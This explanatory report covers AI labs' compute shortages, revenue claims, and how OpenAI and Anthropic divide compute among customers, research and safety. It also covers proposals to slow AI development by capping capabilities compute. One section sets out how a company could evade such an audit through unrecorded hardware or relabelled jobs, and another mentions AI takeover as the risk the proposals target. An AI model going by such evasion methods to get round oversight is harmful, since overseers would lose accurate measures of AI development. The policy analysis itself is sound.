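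Higher prices would also bring demand down to what the lab can serve. Developers who connect their software to a model through an API usually pay by the token, so a price rise affects them directly. Most individual users pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so extra requests cost them nothing until they reach a limit, and tightening that limit works much like raising the price.

A lab may save money by turning away a free user, but it loses profit when it refuses a developer who would have paid more than the cost of the tokens. Refusing such developers is therefore much better evidence that compute limits the lab's sales.

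### OpenAI's shortages, 2022 to 2025

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the site often turned visitors away with a notice that it was at capacity. In November 2023 Altman also paused new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus, the $20 monthly subscription, because use had outgrown capacity after a round of product launches. OpenAI reopened sign-ups about a month later.

OpenAI's power capacity grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the company still ran short of GPUs during that period. In February 2025 it had planned to release GPT-4.5 to Plus and Pro subscribers together. Altman said a GPU shortage forced the company to start with the Pro tier, which cost $200 a month, and to add thousands of GPUs before offering the model more widely (TechSpot, 2025). The following month, a new image generator became so popular that Altman described OpenAI's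 GPUs as "melting" and introduced temporary limits, according to *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* (Nolan, 2025).

The pause in sign-ups and the GPT-4.5 delay are better evidence than the image generator, because in both cases OpenAI postponed something people were willing to pay for. The image generator mainly shows that a viral product can overwhelm almost any fleet of servers for a few weeks.

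### Anthropic in spring 2026

Anthropic's shortage lasted longer and affected its most valuable product, the coding agent Claude Code. The company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026.

In March, Anthropic began counting weekday use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against customers' five-hour limits. It did not change the weekly limits, so customers could do the same amount of work if they did it at other times. PiunikaWeb (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Claude also had a series of outages. The Deep View (2026) reported that Claude's uptime had fallen below 99%, which means more than seven hours offline in a 30-day month.

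Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI made similar choices, beginning to close its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding agent, Codex, rose to four million a week. Yet Axios reported that when Anthropic restricted peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, so OpenAI evidently thought it had enough capacity to compete for Anthropic's customers.

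Other complaints about Claude are harder to interpret. In early March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to "medium", and many programmers said its work had become careless. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that the company was saving compute. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained that the model consumed too many tokens, and a spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to meet demand. In April the company published an account that blamed three separate engineering mistakes (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had a motive to prefer that explanation, but software faults do cause problems like these. The lower setting would have saved compute whatever the reason for it.

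Anthropic released its new model Mythos only to selected large organisations and gave security as the reason. Mythos was also larger and more expensive to run than Anthropic's other models, so a shortage of chips would have led to the same decision.

The clearest evidence that a lack of compute had been limiting Anthropic's sales came when the shortage eased. Around May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. On the same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour restriction for individual subscribers and considerably raised the limits for developers using its Opus models through the API. The developers' limits matter most because those customers pay for each token, so the lower limits had restricted how much Anthropic could sell them.

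Even this case has confounding factors. The new GPUs were due to arrive over the following month, so Anthropic was partly relying on capacity it expected or had obtained elsewhere. OpenAI's more generous limits also gave Anthropic a reason to act quickly.

### Demand and supply across the industry

Even Google, which owns its hardware, has struggled to keep up with demand. Fortune (2025) reported that Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years". Doubling every six months gives a 256-fold increase after four years and a 1,024-fold increase after five, so meeting the target at that rate would take about five years. The target does not imply a thousand times as many chips, because faster chips and more efficient models would supply part of the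 growth.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the shortage was industry-wide and that companies would have preferred to plan for twice the supply. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reported his view that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. Google sells this capacity, so talk of scarcity helps its negotiating position. Pichai did not estimate the sales Google had lost.

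In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number customers wanted. It estimated supply at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second (the range in the table above), covering chips with about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion. The upper demand figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as some Apple engineers, who can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

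So there was probably enough capacity for ordinary chatbot use, and perhaps too little if all those engineers ran long agent sessions. The growth rates were more worrying for the labs. Tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while supply for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates demand would gain on supply by a factor of

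10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9

each year, and even a tenfold surplus would disappear in a little over two years.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The token counts include short search summaries from small models as well as long answers from large ones, and the mix may be changing. If small models account for most of the growth, a tenfold rise in tokens needs much less than ten times the hardware. Supply for agents has also grown faster than the May calculation assumed, which narrows the gap with demand but doesn't close it. In November Epoch AI reported that capacity to run agents worldwide had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips had risen only 2.6-fold.

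If demand exceeds supply, Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Many of those users might lose little, because small models have been catching up quickly with what large ones could do about a year earlier.

### OpenAI's claim that revenue tracks compute

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth (Friar, 2026). She published three years of figures, and dividing them gives the table's last column.

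| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10.5 billion |

The ratio looks very steady, partly because the capacity figures are rounded. Any capacity between 0.15 and 0.25 gigawatts rounds to 0.2, so the true ratio for 2023 could be anywhere from $8 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, even if the revenue figure is exact.

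The choice of unit matters more. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, growing about ninefold over two years, close to the 10-fold growth in revenue. But newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, or about 16-fold over the two years. By that measure, revenue per unit of computing power fell by more than a third.

Even if compute and revenue had grown at exactly the same rate, that would not show that compute produced the revenue. Any two quantities that triple every year keep the same ratio, even if they are unrelated. In OpenAI's case they are surely connected, but either could drive the other. A company can rent more data centres when its revenue grows, or when investors expect it to grow. Friar describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and the revenue pays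 for more compute. A popular model could also have raised both. OpenAI's gigawatt figures also include the chips it uses for research, which bring in no revenue until the research leads to a better product.

Three annual figures can't separate these explanations. A better test would be a change in capacity unrelated to demand, such as a storm that delayed one data centre by six months. If revenue then fell short while customers waited, compute was limiting sales. Friar acknowledges that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. When it is ahead, adding more would not raise sales straight away.

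The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* pointed out that OpenAI was raising money when it released the figures. Altman called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". Investors who believed that would see spending on data centres as almost equivalent to buying sales.

### The investor memo of April 2026

OpenAI made the argument again in an early April memo to its investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The memo is the source of the 1.4-gigawatt estimate for Anthropic in 2025. taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, while OpenAI itself planned to have 30 by 2030. OpenAI wrote that the gap mattered "because compute is now a product constraint".

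The memo came in the same week that Anthropic announced $30 billion in annualised revenue, and it was meant to reassure those who had paid for OpenAI's larger fleet. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so its investors could reasonably have asked why the company with more hardware was selling less. OpenAI answered that Anthropic would soon run out of capacity, and Anthropic's limits and outages that spring made this plausible.

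But OpenAI's own estimates also count against the idea that revenue follows compute. Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in little over three months, while OpenAI expected Anthropic's capacity to take the whole year to double or triple. If Anthropic still had 1.4 gigawatts in April, it was earning about $21 billion a year per gigawatt. With 2 gigawatts, it would have been earning $15 billion per gigawatt, still more than OpenAI's $12.6 billion or less. The comparison is rough because, as Nolan noted, the two companies don't count revenue in exactly the same way, but that difference can't explain why Anthropic's own revenue tripled.

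A lab can raise its revenue per gigawatt by giving customers some of the chips it had used for research, or by selling more valuable work, such as programming, in place of casual conversation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only about 2.4 times as high, according to figures from Kahn. Anthropic was short of compute during this growth. A shortage can keep sales lower than they would otherwise be, but the amount of hardware a lab has does not by itself determine how much it can sell.

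### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but then stopped growing for a while. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

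TickerTrends (2026), a company that sells estimates of business data, found the same slowdown but put revenue somewhat higher. It estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, as the company was releasing GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November.

OpenAI hasn't published its capacity for those months, so outsiders can't calculate its revenue per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would have risen about 20% in two months, and revenue growing at the same rate would have reached $60 billion, close to the target of about $62 billion. The pattern Friar described could have held if new data centres opened late, but not if capacity kept growing while revenue stayed flat.

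The reported causes favour the first reading, since neither is a shortage of chips. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI disputes that its business has stalled. It describes itself as "rapidly growing" and says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Two months is also a short period, and the measure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines active subscriptions with projected customer usage.

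Anthropic had gone through something similar a few months earlier. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, when it had grown about 2.5-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown mainly on customers disliking some of Anthropic's models just as OpenAI released an impressive one. By then Anthropic had the SpaceX data centre and had relaxed its limits.

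A lab's sales are limited by what customers want at its current prices or what its chips can serve, whichever is smaller. Chips limited Anthropic's sales in spring 2026, and by autumn demand was probably what limited OpenAI's. Over a longer period, compute also affects demand, because a lab needs it to develop the model that brings customers back. That is a reason to buy compute for research, but more chips for serving GPT-6.2 would not have made the model more appealing.

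### Does efficiency reduce the need for compute?

In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar argues that a lab that finds a way to serve each request with half the hardware will need more data centres. She appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper steam power made engines worth using in many more places. Similarly, a company that could afford to have AI review only its largest contracts might have it review all of them once the cost falls.

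Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. With an elasticity of ε, a 1% fall in price raises the number of tasks by about ε%. Suppose a lab becomes g times as efficient and cuts its prices by the same factor. Customers then buy g^ε times as many tasks, each of which takes 1/g as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

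g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as many tasks and the lab needs 41% more compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 1.4 times as many tasks and the lab needs 29% less compute. The paradox holds only when the elasticity is above 1. The lab's revenue changes by the same percentages as its compute needs, so Friar's expectation that efficiency will bring in more money also requires an elasticity above 1.

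Friar doesn't estimate the elasticity. Use has soared as the cost of a token has fallen, but some of that growth would have happened at constant prices, because models also became much more capable over those years and many people tried them for the first time.

The effect would be weak where people already have all the AI they want. Few office workers would send ten times as many emails if drafting one became ten times cheaper. It would also be weak where something else limits the work, such as a programmer having to check everything an agent writes. And it can't begin until customers notice the saving. A lab that keeps its prices unchanged earns a higher margin and needs less hardware, while subscribers on a flat fee benefit only if the lab raises their limits.

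During a shortage, more efficient software lets a lab serve more customers with the same chips. Anthropic had customers waiting in April 2026, so it could have used any chips it freed to serve them immediately, without cutting prices, and its fleet would have stayed just as busy. If a lab already has spare capacity, more efficient software leaves even more chips idle unless lower prices or better models bring in enough new work.

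## How labs divide compute among research, customers and safety

When better software frees some chips during a shortage, waiting customers compete for them with researchers who have experiments to run, programmers at the lab who use coding agents all day, and safety teams who need to study new models. How a lab divides its chips among these groups also shows how much of its demand for compute comes from customers.

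### Who decides

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that he spent 30% or 40% of his time on compute. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the interviewer had heard that Anthropic once met daily to divide compute among teams. Rao didn't confirm that the meetings were daily, but said "we meet a lot about compute allocation". Each team explains what it would do with the chips, and the group discusses which use would bring the best return. Rao described these talks as collaborative and not zero-sum, although extra chips for one team are unavailable to the others.

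Anthropic divides its compute among model development, its own staff's use of Claude, and customers. It keeps a minimum amount for model development, even if this makes customers harder to serve. Rao said this was because a better model earns very high returns, especially from businesses. Anthropic can reallocate the rest fairly quickly because it has spent years building software that lets it run any of these jobs on Amazon's, Google's or Nvidia's chips.

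OpenAI makes this decision in more stages. Greg Brockman, its president, told the podcaster Matthew Berman in October 2025 that Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, set the overall split between research and products. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the head of research, divided the research share, and a small team moved GPUs from projects that were winding down to new ones. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering", because people kept coming to him with good ideas. Chen told the journalist Ashlee Vance that December that he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects every month or two.

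Altman had publicly ranked OpenAI's customers a few months earlier, when the release of GPT-5 increased demand. Paying ChatGPT users came first, and developers came second, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated to them. Better service for free users came third, and new demand from developers came last. OpenAI put free users ahead of some developer demand that would have brought in revenue, so it wasn't simply maximising that month's revenue.

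Labs sometimes take compute from research to serve customers. OpenAI did this in March 2025 to keep its new image generator running when demand overloaded its GPUs. Brockman later called it a painful decision that sacrificed the future for the present.

These uses are hard to compare because their benefits arrive at different times. A chip that serves developers earns money the same day, and that revenue is easy to measure. A chip that runs experiments may produce nothing for months, then help to find a method that makes every later model cheaper to train. A lab that always chose the return it could measure would favour customers whenever compute was short, which might delay its next model. Reserving a minimum amount of compute for research guards against that, but it can also protect mediocre experiments while paying customers wait.

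The uses also overlap. Rao described reinforcement learning as basically inference with a reward attached, so software that lets Anthropic serve customers with fewer chips also reduces the number it needs for some of its training.

### What the labs spend on each use

Labs rarely publish how many chips each use gets, so most estimates divide the money instead.

| Lab and period | Serving customers | Research and other uses | Customers' share | Evidence |
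|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | About $5 billion | 26% | Investor documents, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $7 billion | About $9 billion | 45% | Projected research spending and reported cloud bill |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Under $3 billion | Over $5.9 billion | Under 33% | Prospectus |

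OpenAI showed investors the documents behind the 2024 figures in September 2024, and journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw them. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "amortized" research compute, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread it over two years, which would make the actual research spending $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion.

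The result doesn't depend much on this assumption. Customers would have accounted for 31% of the spending if OpenAI had not spread the cost at all, and 23% if it had spread it over three years. A more serious gap is that the $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, so people using OpenAI's models took up more compute than the table shows. Also, the figures for the last three months of 2024 were projections.

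In 2025 the split was closer to even. OpenAI projected spending $9 billion on research compute, which is 55% of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. The remaining $7 billion or so presumably went mostly to inference. The $9 billion and $16.3 billion figures come from different reports and may not cover exactly the same costs, so the true split could easily have been 50–50 or 60–40.

Anthropic's 2026 figures are better evidence because they come from a prospectus, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in one. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that expense went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026)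 reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for customers therefore came with more than $5 of revenue. Anthropic also lets its staff use Claude freely, and Rao said that the compute they use could serve billions of dollars' worth of customers. At the average for those six months, less than $400 million of compute would have brought in $2 billion. Rao argued that giving the compute to staff was still worthwhile because they use it to develop models faster and to find ways of getting more out of each chip.

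### The small share that goes to final runs

Epoch AI also estimated how much of OpenAI's $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking a middle value from each range gives

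63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

With every quantity at the top of its range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research total. The other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, were cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that together they cost about $500 million.

That was one company in one year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, using the two Chinese developers' share-listing documents. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP behind each one and convert it to money:

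cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the H800, the chip Denain and Wu assumed, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% of peak speed and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million, a few per cent of OpenAI's total, so much smaller labs also spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

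Final training runs also do a larger share of the computing than their share of spending suggests. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find a bug. For example, if final runs achieve 30% of the chips' peak speed and experiments achieve 15%, final runs that take 10% of the money do about 18% of the computing.

A lab that is catching up should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

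### Does customer demand drive the buying?

Serving customers took a quarter to a half of labs' compute spending in every period for which figures exist. Labs often justify new data centres by pointing to customers they can't serve, but these figures suggest that customer demand alone doesn't explain how much computing power they need. A lab that only ran its existing models could have managed with much less hardware, at least until its customers switched to a better model.

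Customers influence how much compute labs buy more than their share of it suggests, because their payments help fund research. A lab can also use a new data centre to serve customers even if it uses most of its older ones for other work. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it rented Colossus 1.

But the splits also mean that a shortage of capacity for customers is partly a choice. Suppose a lab gives 30% of its compute to customers and 70% to everything else. Moving a tenth of the total to customers would increase serving capacity by a third and cut the rest by a seventh. A real lab would gain less, because some chips are in the wrong place or badly suited to serving. Still, Anthropic was limiting paying customers in spring 2026 while more than two-thirds of its compute spending went elsewhere, and Rao's floor suggests that this was deliberate.

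At Alibaba, by contrast, Justin Lin had complained that serving customers used up most of his team's compute. So the American labs may devote a large share to research partly because they have so much more compute. Once a lab has enough to serve its customers adequately, it can put the rest into the next model, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Competition probably explains more of the labs' compute purchases up to mid-2026 than customers' immediate demand does.

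### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety research needs the same chips as other AI work but seldom brings in revenue, so it is easy to postpone. In July 2023 OpenAI tried to protect it by promising 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

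Former employees and others familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for more GPUs. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

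The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 would be about 21,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, or 1.2% of the fleet it had two years later. The amount would have been larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would get a fifth of that capacity throughout the four years or a total spread over them.

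In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This version was no longer tied to one team, and it could include work such as filtering harmful requests, which a company with hundreds of millions of users has to do anyway. OpenAI did not publicly explain what would count towards the 20% in either version.

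### Anthropic's measurement of safety compute

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A few days later, Anthropic published measurements that could help outsiders track a slowdown, including how it divides its compute. Anthropic measured compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

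Anthropic found that safety research used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company considers this figure conservative. It excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, and the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that check customers' conversations for misuse. Safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure how many people work on it or how much they achieve.

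Reports differ on what another figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research compute used by AI systems working on AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as those systems' share of all research compute. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of the compute used for AI-led work was twice its share of all research compute.

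The 6% is also a share of research compute, while OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured. If research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research got about 4% of the total. Anthropic spent roughly $430 million a week on compute in the second quarter, so 4% would be about $17 million a week.

One week is a small sample, since a safety team might run a large experiment one week and spend the next reading the results. Anthropic also did the classification itself, and it benefits from appearing careful. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

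### Slowing development by moving compute

Some researchers want to use these divisions to control the pace of AI development. A lab would keep all its chips but use fewer of them for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. The rest would go to customers and to safety research.

The most detailed proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the first stage, each company would record every job run on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, how long it ran, and the code and data it used. The company would then classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and publish the totals after an outside auditor had checked them.

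In the second stage, companies would limit the share that goes to capabilities. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with invented numbers:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1% or 2% is customer use that also provides training data. Larsen and Dean count it towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66% before the change and 20% after it.

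Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster. Larsen and Dean think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A simple calculation suggests why the delay is limited. Cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the total leaves less than a quarter of it, which by Greenblatt's rule would roughly halve the pace of research. But labs keep adding chips. If a lab's fleet triples every year, 15% of the fleet will equal the original amount after

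ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.35 years

or about 16 months. A limit on the share slows research relative to what it would have been, but it doesn't stop research compute from growing.

The lab also has to find a use for the other chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get more than two and a half times as much compute as before. Anthropic could probably have sold much of that in spring 2026. OpenAI would have found it harder that autumn, when its revenue was flat, and might have had to cut prices or leave chips idle.

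### How a lab could evade an audit

The proposal depends on deciding which jobs advance capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Nobody could evade that definition by relabelling a job, but it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. Westover and Sheffield want to exempt some of this work, partly because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to restrict some harmless work. They would mostly ignore jobs that use little compute.

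This rule could discourage some useful safety research. A method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and under a tight limit, research on such a method would compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same 15%.

A binding limit would also give companies a reason to cheat. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown under that pressure. A company could run experiments on hardware missing from its records, or describe capabilities research as something else. Executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them. Projects could also be misclassified without anyone lying, if researchers gradually learned which descriptions counted as safety.

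Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They also want companies to report the figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. With further measures, they think an audit could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a lab with a 15% limit could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than allowed. This would weaken the slowdown considerably but not cancel it, because the lab in the example started at 66%.

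### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

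The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The way companies divide their compute may partly explain this small effect. Final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. Its researchers can also use the chips meant for pre-training for experiments until January, unless the company gives those chips to customers or safety teams or leaves them idle.

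## Why capacity is ordered years ahead, and how much to order

A lab can move its chips from one use to another within days, but adding more takes much longer. Someone has to make the chips, build a data center for them and connect it to the electricity grid, and some of these steps take more than two years. So a lab has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have.

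### From a chip design to a working data centre

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but don't manufacture them. They rely mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. Its newest processes in large-scale production are called 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and raising production to full volume now takes five to seven years. Designers have to fit each chip to the process that will make it, so TSMC knows their product plans several years ahead.

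A customer who wants more of an existing chip can skip development but still needs factory capacity. TSMC can add some by converting machines from older processes. Beyond that, it has to build a new factory, which takes two to three years, as techsoda reported in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC joins the two on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using a method called CoWoS. *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) forecast in June 2026 that both the memory and the packaging would stay scarce for a long time. Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer production because the machines arrive in months. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put the wait for them at seven to nine months or more.

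Meanwhile, a developer has to put up a building for the chips, which takes about two years. The building needs large transformers to lower the voltage from long-distance power lines to a usable level, and these take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the grid needs new lines or substations, the wait can be five to 15 years, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026). Shortages of skilled workers and opposition from local residents threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

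| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| New chip-making process, from development to full volume | 5–7 years |
| New chip factory | 2–3 years |
| Machines for advanced packaging | At least 7–9 months |
| Data-centre building | 1–3 years |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years |
| Installing chips after delivery | A few weeks to 3 months |

Many of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one determines the completion date. If a developer starts a two-year building and orders a transformer on the same day, the finished building will be without power for more than five months. Developers therefore order power equipment before they have a customer. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity. A lab waits less if it rents from a developer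 that has already ordered its equipment, which is how Dario Amodei can speak of "a year or two" for a new data centre.

### The tightest step in late 2026

TSMC's managers thought their own wafers were the main limit. In January they told analysts that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the call. By September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both of TSMC's newest processes and of packaging.

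In October TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for power, construction and its customers' finances. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that the company had sent a team to the United States to check on electricity and building sites. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since Asian chip shares were falling that day. But it was also investing $60 billion to $64 billion in new capacity in 2026, which would be a costly mistake without the demand.

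Electricity is more often the limit at a particular site. Mercer blames delays to some projects on a lack of power rather than a lack of chips. Both accounts can be right if advanced chips limited the industry's total computing capacity in late 2026 while power determined which data centres could open on time. This is a judgement, because nobody outside the industry knows how many finished chips are waiting for a power connection.

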